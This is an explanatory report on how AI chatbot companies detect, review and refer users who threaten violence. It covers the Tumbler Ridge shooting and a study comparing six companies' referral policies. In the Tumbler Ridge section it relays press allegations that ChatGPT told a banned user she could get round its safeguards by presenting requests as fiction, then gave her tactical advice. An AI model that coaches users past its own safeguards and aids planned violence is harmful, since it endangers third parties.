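# How AI chatbots should respond to users who threaten harm, and who should set the standard

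## What happens when someone tells a chatbot they mean to harm others?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that reply to written messages in ordinary language. Most people use them for work, study or conversation, but a few write that they mean to hurt someone or ask for help doing it. The company that runs the chatbot must then decide how the program should reply, whether an employee should read the exchange, and whether to tell the police. Each company currently makes these decisions for itself.

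Dangerous intent here means a user's stated or implied aim of seriously harming someone. A response protocol is the fixed series of steps a company follows once a conversation shows such intent. Its last step may be a proactive referral, in which the company reports the conversation to the police or another state authority without being asked. US privacy law permits this in an emergency but does not require it. Referrals are rare. ChatGPT has at least 800 million weekly users. Its maker, OpenAI, passed more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese technology news report *OpenAI：ChatGPT可自动终止表现出暴力执念的对话* (IT之家, 2026).

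### One conversation, five stages

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from chat to courtroom into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. As a hypothetical example, Owen has lost his job at a furniture warehouse and blames his manager. On Monday evening he tells a chatbot about the dismissal. On Tuesday he asks how to find out which shifts a manager works. On Wednesday he writes that he will shoot his manager on Friday and has a gun in his car.

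No one but Owen reads the conversation while it is happening. His messages go to an AI model on the company's servers, and the company keeps a copy. At this point, only the chatbot's reply has to be decided, and that depends on how the company trained it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence, while still allowing neutral questions about violence for factual, historical or educational reasons.

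Messages that look harmless on their own can together suggest that a user means to harm someone. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which OpenAI introduced to catch such patterns. A specially trained model writes these short factual notes on earlier worrying messages, and ChatGPT can draw on them in a later chat. In OpenAI's own tests of harm-to-others cases spread over several chats, safe replies improved by 52% on the model that was then ChatGPT's default. The company gave no starting rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model still missed the pattern.

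OpenAI detects threats with separate software, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as threatening and harmless), reasoning models and blocklists. At this stage, no person has seen what Owen wrote. The software can let his messages pass or flag them for staff. Cheon and colleagues point out that the company's purpose in processing his words has already changed from only answering him to looking for risk.

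At the review stage, a member of staff reads the messages. OpenAI says its reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules that warrants a ban, or escalate the case for deeper investigation. Staff then assess the risk against structured criteria and may consult mental health and behavioural experts. The investigation can extend well beyond the chat. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, describes this work in *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a 2026 New York Times story republished by Malaysia's The Star. Investigators find out where the user lives, what he has posted elsewhere and whether he seems to have the means to carry out the threat.

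The reviewers have to decide whether the case meets the company's referral threshold, the conditions a conversation must satisfy before the company goes to the police. OpenAI's threshold is an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, where "imminent" means that the harm appears about to happen. Owen has mentioned a person, a weapon and a day, which makes his case easier than most, but OpenAI says it may refer a user who has mentioned none of these. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told the newspaper that the police, rather than the company, should determine which threats are credible.

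If the company refers Owen to the police, they receive all or part of the conversation and information about his account. Officers can look for him, warn the manager, or set the report aside. Mike German, a former FBI agent, said in the same story that law enforcement can do little with reports that are not "timely, relevant and actionable".

Subsequent use begins when the police pass the material to prosecutors and courts. The purpose changes again, from preventing harm to punishing someone, and Cheon and colleagues argue that this change needs its own justification even where the referral was right. Suppose Owen owns no gun and never meant to go near the warehouse. His conversation is then a false positive, meaning one that a company flagged or referred as dangerous although the user was not going to harm anyone. By that point the chat is still in a police file, and a prosecutor may treat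 the words themselves as the offence.

### The range of responses

A company has many options short of calling the police, which differ in how far they reach beyond the chat. The mildest is for the chatbot to keep talking with care, asking what happened and taking the user's anger seriously without encouraging it.

Refusal is a firmer response, and it can be full or partial. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its chatbot Claude to behave, gives the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill a sister. Claude should withhold the instructions and could also address the stated intent. That might mean discouraging the user from acting, or pointing them to a helpline, a mental health professional or an emergency service.

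Some chatbots can also close the conversation. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations* reported in 2025 that two Claude models could do so as a last resort with persistently abusive users, but not when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. IT之家 reported that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT can end conversations that show a fixation on violence. Closing the chat keeps the chatbot from reinforcing the fixation, but also ends its chance to talk the person down.

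A company can also limit or ban the user's account. OpenAI may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the same person from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, but those figures cover all types of violations, and violence may be a small part of them. Banning a user does not alert anyone outside the company. OpenAI banned one user without reporting them, and that user later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

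The strongest responses involve a third party. In an alert, the company notifies a parent, a contact the user has chosen or a crisis service. In a proactive referral, it sends the conversation to the state. Cheon and colleagues distinguish the two by what tends to follow: an alert mainly leads to care, while a referred conversation can become an investigative lead or evidence. A company can also combine responses, so Owen might get a calming reply, a ban and a visit from the police on the same night.

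### Dangerous intent and dangerous subjects

Software can detect a dangerous subject fairly easily from its vocabulary, but intent is harder to detect because people with quite different purposes use the same words. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) opens with a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for a holiday, doing a school project or building explosives. For such cases, OpenAI trains the model to be as helpful as it safely can, which may mean giving a partial or general reply instead of a flat refusal.

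Anthropic approaches the problem by imagining 1,000 users sending the same message, since Claude's reply works as a policy for everyone who might plausibly send it. If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, most senders are curious or want to stay safe, and Claude can tell them what to keep apart and why. Claude should be more hesitant to give detailed instructions for making the gas. By this reasoning, some requests are too dangerous to grant even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are acceptable even if most senders intend harm, because they could do little harm with the answer.

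Researchers build the same distinction into detection software. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, includes instructions to distinguish prompts about a sensitive topic, which are usually safe, from prompts that promote or enable it.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots respond to a user's intent or only to the topic. It used 115 tasks, each written in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version, with the task itself kept as constant as possible. A model that reacts only to the topic will treat all three alike. Many models were inconsistent, safe on one version of a task and unsafe on another, and slightly rewording an ambiguous request could change whether the answer was safe. Keeping the answer general did not reliably make it safe either. Models did better when they turned the request into a safer task and helped with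 that. The test consists of separate written requests, so it does not cover a case like Owen's, where the intent emerges over three evenings.

Even a plain statement of intent can mislead. A novelist may want a convincing threat for a character, and Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the value of creative work against the possibility that someone is using fiction as a shield. Other people are joking, but in the example of the knife and the sister, Anthropic thinks it fine for Claude to stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if the user claims it was a joke. Marple told the newspaper that some researchers also write credible-sounding threats to see how chatbots handle them.

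Some people write down violent thoughts to vent. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) describes a user who wrote in September that she would attack a sheriff's office. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. A reviewer who has only the text cannot easily tell such an entry from a plan. The company may also be wrong about who wrote a threat. Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, suggested that someone could impersonate an enemy and type threats to send armed police to that person's door.

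The opposite error is to miss intent that the user never states. A soldier blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025. Five days earlier, he had asked ChatGPT about an explosive material, how much of it he could legally buy, and which phones he could activate without giving personal information. None of the questions The Star quotes contains a threat. Marple thinks chatbot conversations are easier to judge than search queries, however, because they contain much more of what the person was thinking.

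### Threats to others and self-harm

Companies may treat a user who threatens suicide differently from one who threatens someone else. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it might refer imminent threats against others to the police, but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Al-Sibai quoted critics who doubted that the exemption would last, and many readers feared that armed officers would make a mental health crisis worse.

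Cheon and colleagues recommend the same division. They note that suicide and self-harm are not crimes in most jurisdictions, and that fear of forced intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. They do not call the division a strict requirement, partly because US health privacy rules allow clinicians to tell the police about a risk of self-harm.

*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes OpenAI's alert system for self-harm. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a brief message saying that self-harm has come up, but includes none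 of the chat. The user has chosen the recipient and knows that a message may go out. Users whom a company refers to the police have no such assurance. Cheon and colleagues examined the public documents of six large US companies, and none disclosed whether users would learn of a referral afterwards.

Self-harm and violence against others can overlap. The Las Vegas driver shot himself, and the explosion injured seven bystanders. A protocol that routes self-harm and violence differently needs a rule for people who intend both.

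### What a standard can govern, and who could set it

A shared standard could govern what the chatbot says, including when it must refuse and how it should speak to a teenager. OpenAI publishes its own rules on this in the Model Spec, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 revision. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI is limiting the practical information about weapons that it gives to users under 18.

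A standard could also govern how the company monitors conversations, who reviews them, when it bans someone and where it sets the threshold for referral. At present, users depend on each company's own terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), for example, warns that people who break the company's rules may lose access.

Or it could require the company to publish information such as its criteria, its number of referrals and its known mistakes. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for 2027, according to Constantin, but the report is voluntary and OpenAI can decide what to include. A law could regulate one of these matters without the others. For example, it could require every company to publish a yearly count of referrals without specifying when to call the police.

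Several kinds of institution could set the standard. Chatbot companies already make their own rules and could agree on common ones. Industry organisations could draft a protocol for their members. Courts could decide what reasonable care requires as they rule on lawsuits against the companies. Legislatures could pass laws that require, permit or forbid particular steps. Regulators could write detailed rules under those laws and check whether companies follow them.

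## What did the Tumbler Ridge case show about leaving the decision to one company?

In June 2025 OpenAI decided, under its own rules, not to tell the police about a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight months later she killed eight people. Canadian ministers pressed the company to change its threshold for referring users to the police. People still disagree about whether a report would have saved anyone.

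### The ban in June 2025

Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, told two Canadian ministers that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations several times that month. The case then went to human reviewers. Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, writes that her messages described gun violence scenarios. Some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian authorities.

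OpenAI's internal test at the time was whether a conversation showed "credible and imminent planning". It decided that this one did not, and banned the account without making a report. After the shooting, OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered a referral and concluded that the messages did not warrant one, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*.

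British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, gives a different version. It alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested that claim.

### The second account and the attack

She got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but it found this account only after her name became public.

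Press reports describe what she did with it. In September 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones published what it said were her conversations, without disclosing its sources. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarises the article. OpenAI reportedly closed the first account because she had asked for advice on mass-killing scenarios targeting a real shopping mall. On the second account, ChatGPT reportedly told her that she could get round its safeguards by presenting her requests as fiction, and then gave her tactical advice. OpenAI did not respond to The Canadian Press about the Mother Jones article. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes another media report, from November, alleging that the chatbot had also engaged in violent fantasies in the months before the attack.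 If these reports are accurate, ChatGPT was helping a user OpenAI had already banned for violent content, and no one at the company had noticed that she was back.

On 10 February 2026 she shot her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five pupils and an education assistant before killing herself. Police arrived within two minutes of the first call. They first announced one victim too many, and B.C. RCMP's *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026) corrected the number the next day.

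OpenAI met provincial officials that day and the next about possibly opening an office in British Columbia. Premier David Eby said the company raised no concerns at either meeting, though the second took place a couple of hours after police named the shooter. On 12 February, OpenAI asked Eby's principal secretary how to contact the RCMP, according to CFJC Today's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented ‘horrific’ Tumbler Ridge* (2026). This suggests that, eight months after weighing a referral, the company still had no established contact at the police force that would have received it.

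### How OpenAI changed its threshold

The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban on 20 February. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, where its safety staff met several ministers on 24 February. Solomon told BetaKit that the ministers were disappointed because the company had offered no "concrete changes" (*OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*). The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation.

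Two days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote back to Solomon that under its revised criteria the company would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account today. The old test was whether the user was planning violence. OpenAI now looks for an "imminent and credible" risk, which does not require the user to have named a target, a means or a time. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reassessment of how sensitive OpenAI's automated systems should be.

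On 28 April, OpenAI set out the same threshold in a public notice to users everywhere, using firmer wording than before. The company had written in an earlier post that it "may refer" an imminent threat to the police, but in the notice it wrote "we notify law enforcement" when a conversation meets the threshold.

The threshold still includes imminence, but the attack came about eight months after the ban, so a reviewer in June 2025 could have concluded in good faith that no violence was imminent. O'Leary did not explain how the new criteria would have led to a different decision. OpenAI may now read "imminent" more loosely, or the conversation may have contained signs of urgency that did not count under the old test because they did not amount to a plan. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing the conversation and the detailed criteria.

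O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the work began before the shooting, but the company does not seem to have applied the revised criteria to accounts it had already banned. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported in March that Solomon had asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to reassess every message flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP. Altman agreed to review earlier cases under the new standards, according to a statement from Solomon quoted by the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM.

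Eby, who spoke to Altman the next day, asked for an apology. Altman apologized in a letter dated 23 April, which Eby posted online. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," Altman wrote, according to Miami Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman apologizes for not alerting police*. Eby had earlier given the company some credit for coming forward after the killings, but called its silence before them a "colossal, horrific mistake", CJDC-TV's *Eby credits OpenAI for coming clean after mass killings in Tumbler Ridge* reported.

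### Where the process failed

Giansante argues that the failure came after detection, in a threshold that OpenAI had set for itself and for which it was accountable to nobody. The handling of the first account supports her argument, because the software found the messages, people read them, and some of those people saw a danger. O'Leary's letter also supports it, because if OpenAI would now refer the same account on the same messages, the criteria made the difference.

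The threshold may not be the whole explanation, however. If British Columbia's allegation is correct, the reviewers thought the case was serious enough to report, but their superiors disagreed. A lower threshold would have made it harder for the superiors to justify not reporting it, but it would not have settled who made the final decision. That would take a separate rule, such as one requiring leaders to record their reasons when they overrule a reviewer.

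OpenAI also failed later to detect her second account. It had treated banning the first account as a sufficient response, but a ban only works if the user cannot return, and opening another account is easy. The ban also gave her a reason to be more careful about what she typed. If OpenAI had made a referral in June, someone outside the company would at least have known about her after the account closed.

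### Would a report have prevented the attack?

Eby said in February that it "looks like" OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the killings. The province went further in its lawsuit, claiming that "one telephone call" to the RCMP could have prevented them. For that to be true, the police would have had to learn something new from the call and act on it effectively.

The police already knew a good deal about her. Officers had gone to the family home several times over several years because of concerns about her mental health, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting*. More than once they had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act and taken her to hospital. About two years before the attack, they seized guns from the home but laid no charges. They later returned the guns to their lawful owner, who had petitioned for their return. They last had contact with her in 2025.

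The police have not shown that she used the returned guns. Dwayne McDonald, the RCMP's commanding officer in the province, said that the main weapon was of unknown origin and that his force had never held it. He also said that the shotgun was unregistered and that the police had never seized it, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge school shooting suspect was ‘hunting,’ RCMP says* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether officers acting on a report in June 2025 would have found either gun in the house. The criminal investigation was still open in July 2026, according to B.C. RCMP's *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation and recent announcement* (2026).

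Any intervention in June would also have had to remain effective until the following February. The earlier ones had not lasted. She had come home from hospital, and the guns had gone back to their owner. Another visit might have ended the same way.

On the other hand, a report from OpenAI would have been more useful to the police because of what they already knew. A stranger's violent messages are hard to interpret, but officers in Tumbler Ridge could have considered these alongside a history of hospital stays and guns in the home. Nothing made public so far indicates that anyone knew about both the messages and that history before the attack.

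A later report to the police might have helped more than one in June. If press coverage of her second account is accurate, she was discussing violence with ChatGPT in the months just before the attack, when a warning would have been fresher and the weapons perhaps easier to find. OpenAI could not give that warning because it did not know she had returned. A report would have given the police a chance to intervene that they otherwise lacked, but the evidence does not show how good that chance was.

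### The premier's objection and a reply to it

After his call with Altman, Eby said it was "not acceptable" that companies decide for themselves whether to report and that their standards are inconsistent, according to CKOM. That objection does not depend on whether a report would have worked. He asked OpenAI to join him in calling for a national minimum duty to report for all AI companies, according to Q107's *B.C. premier says OpenAI CEO is prepared to apologize to Tumbler Ridge*.

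The Canadian government's first response shows why he wanted a rule for the whole industry. Ministers got promises from OpenAI within days, but these bound only that company. In late February Solomon told BetaKit that the government had not yet met with Google, Meta or Anthropic about when they call the police. A user whom OpenAI now reports could write the same messages to another company's chatbot, and that company would apply its own threshold for reporting.

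The main reply is that a chatbot company is badly placed to judge who is dangerous. Diab, a Canadian law professor, notes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police and health services already knew about the shooter's crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had "only the content of a chat window". Professionals who assess threats look at a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons as well as what the person says, and still find the task hard. Diab concludes that a legal duty to report would push companies to report ambiguous messages to protect themselves. He suggests that the deeper failure may have been in mental health care. Larry Neufeld, who represents Tumbler Ridge in the provincial legislature, also blamed the mental health system and worried that the focus on AI was drawing attention away from it. Eby acknowledged that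 serious questions about that system remained.

Diab's argument is stronger against asking a company to predict violence than against asking it to pass on a warning. A company that lacks context can overestimate or underestimate a threat, and in June 2025 the missing context would have made the case look more serious. Diab wants governments to negotiate voluntary standards with each major provider, with input from police and mental health professionals. He and Eby both want public authorities to help set the threshold, but they disagree about whether the law should compel companies to follow it.

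Whoever sets the threshold will need to know how the company applied the last one, and OpenAI has resisted sharing that information with outsiders. British Columbia asked for the shooter's chat history, and the company refused. In February, the province's privacy commissioner requested details of OpenAI's policies and of the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT. She opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and in September she ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI asked a court to review that order, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The RCMP said in September that every company it had asked for material in the criminal investigation had complied. But Solomon, who had negotiated the changes to OpenAI's protocol, did not know about the specific conversations that Mother Jones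 described until the magazine published them, according to his office.

The public may soon be able to read the shooter's ChatGPT conversations. A California judge hearing the lawsuits against OpenAI has ordered their release, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (5 December 2026).

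## What do the companies' own rules say, and how much do they differ?

British Columbia's premier complained that AI companies follow inconsistent standards when they decide whether to report a user. Their public documents differ mostly in how much they reveal. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta state that they may report users to the police or other authorities. Google and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, reserve the right to disclose user information without saying who would receive it.

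Cheon and colleagues compared these six companies in October 2026, using 27 documents, including privacy policies, terms of service and safety notices. They worked out which conditions would justify a proactive referral, then checked which of them each company had disclosed. They did not examine any actual referrals, so their results cover what the companies tell the public, not how staff behave.

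### When is it right to pass a conversation to the police?

The study uses contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. On this theory, people share information in settings that have their own expectations, and passing it on breaches their privacy when it goes against those expectations. Information can therefore be private without being secret. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer.

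Nissenbaum describes each transfer of information by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the condition under which it is shared, such as consent or confidentiality. If any of these changes, the transfer needs a new justification. When a company refers a chat to the police, the recipient, the kind of information and the condition can all change.

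The theory is hard to apply to chatbots because people have not yet settled what to expect of them. Cheon and colleagues therefore start from the position that a company should use a conversation only to reply to the user, and must justify any other use. They accept automated detection and staff review if the company discloses their scope and standards, but they want strict conditions before the company shares anything with the state. They acknowledge that their starting position is a value judgment, not a finding about what users expect. Someone who gave public safety more weight might instead ask the company to justify not reporting a threat.

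Comparing chatbots with settings that already have rules can only suggest suitable rules for chatbots, because no setting matches exactly. Patients tell therapists dangerous thoughts, but therapists owe their patients confidentiality, while chatbot companies don't owe it to their users. Companies store and monitor social media posts, but people write those for others to read. Email is private, but it goes to a person.

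The study uses three sets of US rules on preventing harm as benchmarks. The first is the federal health privacy rules. The second is the emergency disclosure exception in the Stored Communications Act, which lets a provider give user data to the authorities to prevent death or serious injury. The study leaves open whether that act applies to chatbot companies. The third is California's law for psychotherapists, which includes a legal duty to take reasonable steps to protect someone from a known dangerous person, called a duty to protect.

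### The eight criteria

Cheon and colleagues arrive at eight criteria and classify each as required, presumptive or recommended. A company cannot justify a referral that fails a required criterion. It can make a referral that fails a presumptive criterion only under a narrow exception that it has published in advance. Recommended criteria give users more protection, but a referral that fails them may still be justified.

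| Criterion | What it asks | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Does the case involve serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required |
| Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | Is it clear which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive |
| Judgment | Does a person decide, using facts in the conversation, and has the company published which facts matter? | Required |
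| Recipient | Do only risks to others go to the police, with self-harm going elsewhere? | Recommended |
| Data passed on | Does the company disclose what kinds of data it sends, and send only what is necessary? | Required |
| Later use | Does the state separately control the use of the conversation to punish the user? | Recommended, for the state |
| Notice | Does the company publish its criteria and procedure in advance? | Required |
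| | Does it tell the user about the referral once the danger has passed? | Recommended |

The strength of each condition partly follows the three sets of rules used as benchmarks. All three require serious harm, so severity is required. Only California's rules require an identifiable victim, so that condition is presumptive. All three also require imminence in some form, but the authors allow exceptions because a strict requirement would miss a user who is clearly preparing an attack but has not mentioned a date.

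Their exception applies only when the conversation shows concrete means and preparations, and a person confirms that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. Someone who writes that he has bought a gun for an attack could qualify even if he has not chosen a day or a place. If a user angrily writes "I want to kill them" but shows no sign of preparation, the exception would not apply, and the company might point that user to counselling instead. Owen, the warehouse worker in the earlier example, would not need the exception because he named his manager, a day and a gun, but a reviewer would still have to find the threat credible.

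OpenAI's current threshold is looser in one respect, since the company can refer a user who has not stated a target, a means or a time. Cheon and colleagues worry that this moves companies towards reporting people for what they might do rather than for plans they have revealed. Their own rule might not have led to a report in the Tumbler Ridge case. That depends on whether the June 2025 messages showed preparations, and OpenAI has not published them.

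The study also has a rule for users who intend both violence and suicide. If someone writes that he will harm his family and then kill himself, the company would judge the risk to the family under the ordinary criteria and direct him to crisis support for the suicide risk. It would send the police only the part of the conversation about the danger to others. Separating the data is easier than separating the response, because officers who go to the house will meet one person with both intentions.

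### How the authors judged the documents

Three of the study's four authors independently judged each of the six companies on eight points, for 48 judgments each. They left out the later-use criterion because it applies to the state, and they counted advance notice and notification after a referral as separate points. All three agreed on 40 of the 48 judgments in the first round and 41, or 85%, in the final one. Every disagreement was two against one, and they adopted the majority view.

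Agreement varied by question. The evaluators agreed about every company on imminence, target, human judgment, recipient and notification after a referral. Some of these were easy to judge; for example, no company mentioned notifying users afterwards. They agreed about only four companies on severity and on advance notice, and about only three on the data passed on. The evaluators worked from the same guidelines, so their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently but doesn't show that the guidelines are right.

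The evidence is uneven too. The law enforcement documents from Google, Microsoft and Meta are company-wide and not written specifically for chatbots. The paper identifies no law enforcement policy for xAI and does not cover the version of Grok inside the social network X. Companies' internal rules may also be stricter or looser than their published ones.

### What the six companies disclose

The table below shows the study's interpretation of the documents as they stood in October 2026. This interpretation treats OpenAI's safety notice as overriding its privacy policy.

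| Company | Harm that can lead to a report | Must it be imminent? | Who is at risk | Who decides | Who receives the report | Data passed on | What users learn in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Violence against people | Yes | Other people, who need not be named | Trained staff | Police, for risks to others only | Personal data, including use of the service | The criteria, and the steps from detection to referral |
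| Meta | Harm to people, rights or property; fraud | No, one example among several grounds | The user or others | Not stated | Police, government bodies and others | "Information" | The situations, and that detection can lead to police contact |
| Microsoft | Danger of death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | No, emergencies are one ground | Any person; the company | Not stated | Police | "Limited information", which can include content | The situations |
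| Anthropic | Serious harm to people or property | Not mentioned | Any person | Not stated | Police, government bodies and others | Inputs, outputs, actions and possibly more | The situations |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | Not mentioned | Google, its users or the public | Not stated | Not named | Personal information | The purpose only |
| xAI | Risks to rights, property or personal safety | Not mentioned | The company, its customers or any person | Not stated | Not named | Inputs and outputs | The purpose only |

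OpenAI discloses the most, and it is the only company to state that people decide whether to refer a user. But users cannot tell from the phrase "imminent and credible" which facts would lead a reviewer to find such a risk, and OpenAI has not published the "structured criteria" it mentions for assessing risk.

Meta, Google and xAI disclose that staff may read conversations, but none of them says whether this review plays a part in deciding to contact the police. Under Meta's AI terms, review "may be automated or manual (human)". Anthropic and Microsoft describe only the belief the company must hold, such as a "good-faith belief" that disclosure is necessary. Users of these five companies' chatbots cannot tell from the documents whether a person would check a threat before the company reported it.

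The rules also differ in which harms they cover. Suppose Owen had written that he would burn down the warehouse at night, when it was empty. Anthropic allows itself to share data to prevent serious harm to property, so it could report him. Google and xAI could also report him under their clauses about property. OpenAI's safety notice covers only harm to other people, so this threat seems to fall outside it.

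However, these clauses mostly permit the company to act, so a company that reserves the right to report almost anything may report very little. Anthropic's terms let it report users to the police at its "sole discretion", so readers cannot tell whether its staff apply a stricter or looser test than OpenAI's. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counted two reports by Anthropic to the police within six weeks and found no published threshold for either.

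Some entries in the table depend on how one reads a single sentence. Google's most specific wording mentions bomb threats and school shootings, but it appears under a heading about emergency requests from governments, so Cheon and colleagues did not count it as a rule for unrequested reports. They treated a sentence in Anthropic's policy about "imminent physical harm or death" the same way. On a more generous reading, that sentence names imminent danger as one ground for a report. Microsoft could do worse on a stricter reading, because nothing in its documents confirms that its answers about unrequested reports apply to its chatbot, Copilot.

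Users are also more likely to learn that the police have asked about them than that a company has reported them to the police. Every company except xAI has a policy of notifying users when a government requests their data, with exceptions for cases such as emergencies. Google promises delayed notice if it learns that an emergency has passed. No company promises to notify users when it refers them to the police on its own initiative. The study recommends such notice but does not require it, partly because telling a dangerous user too early could defeat the purpose of the referral.

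### OpenAI's two sets of rules

OpenAI's lead in the table depends on which of its documents you read. Its April 2026 safety notice limits police referrals to imminent and credible risks of harm to others. Its broader US privacy policy, updated in September, allows it to share personal data with governments to protect its rights or property, to protect the safety of users or the public, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. That wording would allow OpenAI to report Owen's threat to burn an empty building after all.

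At first, the three evaluators treated the privacy policy as the real limit, and all of them concluded that OpenAI had not narrowed its referrals. They then adopted a rule that a document specifically about referrals outranks a general one. After rereading the seven affected judgments, all three concluded that OpenAI had limited referrals to violence and to imminent risks, although its documents had not changed. If the general clauses take precedence, none of the six companies limits its referrals to violence or to imminent risks.

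Each reading has some support. The notice deals directly with the question and describes what OpenAI does, while the privacy policy describes what it may do. Both can be true if OpenAI normally follows the narrow rule but reserves a wider power. But the privacy policy is newer, and OpenAI updated it without adding the notice's limits, so a user who relied on the notice could not be sure that the company would stay within them.

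As a remedy, Cheon and colleagues propose that OpenAI add a sentence to its privacy policy stating that the safety notice governs any referral it makes on its own initiative. If the company already works that way, the change would take little effort. On either reading, OpenAI is the only company that discloses its use of human judgment, a procedure from detection to referral, and a practice of not sending self-harm cases to the police.

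### Why companies leave the rules vague

Companies have reasons to leave themselves discretion. They cannot list every kind of danger in advance, a narrow rule may miss a real attack, and a firm promise could create legal liability if staff fail to follow it. A dangerous user could also learn from a published list what to leave out. Cheon and colleagues ask companies to publish only the facts that decide a referral, such as a target or a weapon, and not how the detection software works. This would reduce the risk of evasion but not remove it, since a user who knows that dates matter can avoid giving one.

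Vague rules may also lead people to say less, even when they need help, because they cannot tell what a company will report. The evidence comes from research on government surveillance, not chatbots. Research that the study cites found that after Edward Snowden's revelations about US surveillance, views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell and people made fewer searches for terms they thought might attract official attention. Chatbot users may react differently, and nobody has yet surveyed whether knowing about referral policies makes them less likely to seek help.

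The companies have been more specific about alerts to a parent or a friend. In July 2026 Meta announced alerts for parents whose teenagers show signs of distress in conversations with its chatbot. It described which conversations qualify, such as those with a clear reference to self-harm, and promised that staff would review every flagged chat before sending an alert. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta said it would alert the parent. OpenAI published similar steps for its Trusted Contact system.

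Alerts are also spreading from self-harm to violence. Since July, OpenAI has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). A company can more easily publish a low threshold for alerting parents than for referring a user to the police, because a mistaken alert is more likely to worry a parent than to bring armed officers to the door. But the greater risk from a mistaken referral also gives users more reason to want a clear rule on when companies contact the police.

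### Can users ask the chatbot instead?

In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) put the same five questions about user welfare and privacy to an older and a newer model from each of four companies: OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They then compared the replies with each company's website and technical documents. The questions did not cover threats to others, but they included how the chatbot handles severe distress and when the company shares conversations with third parties.

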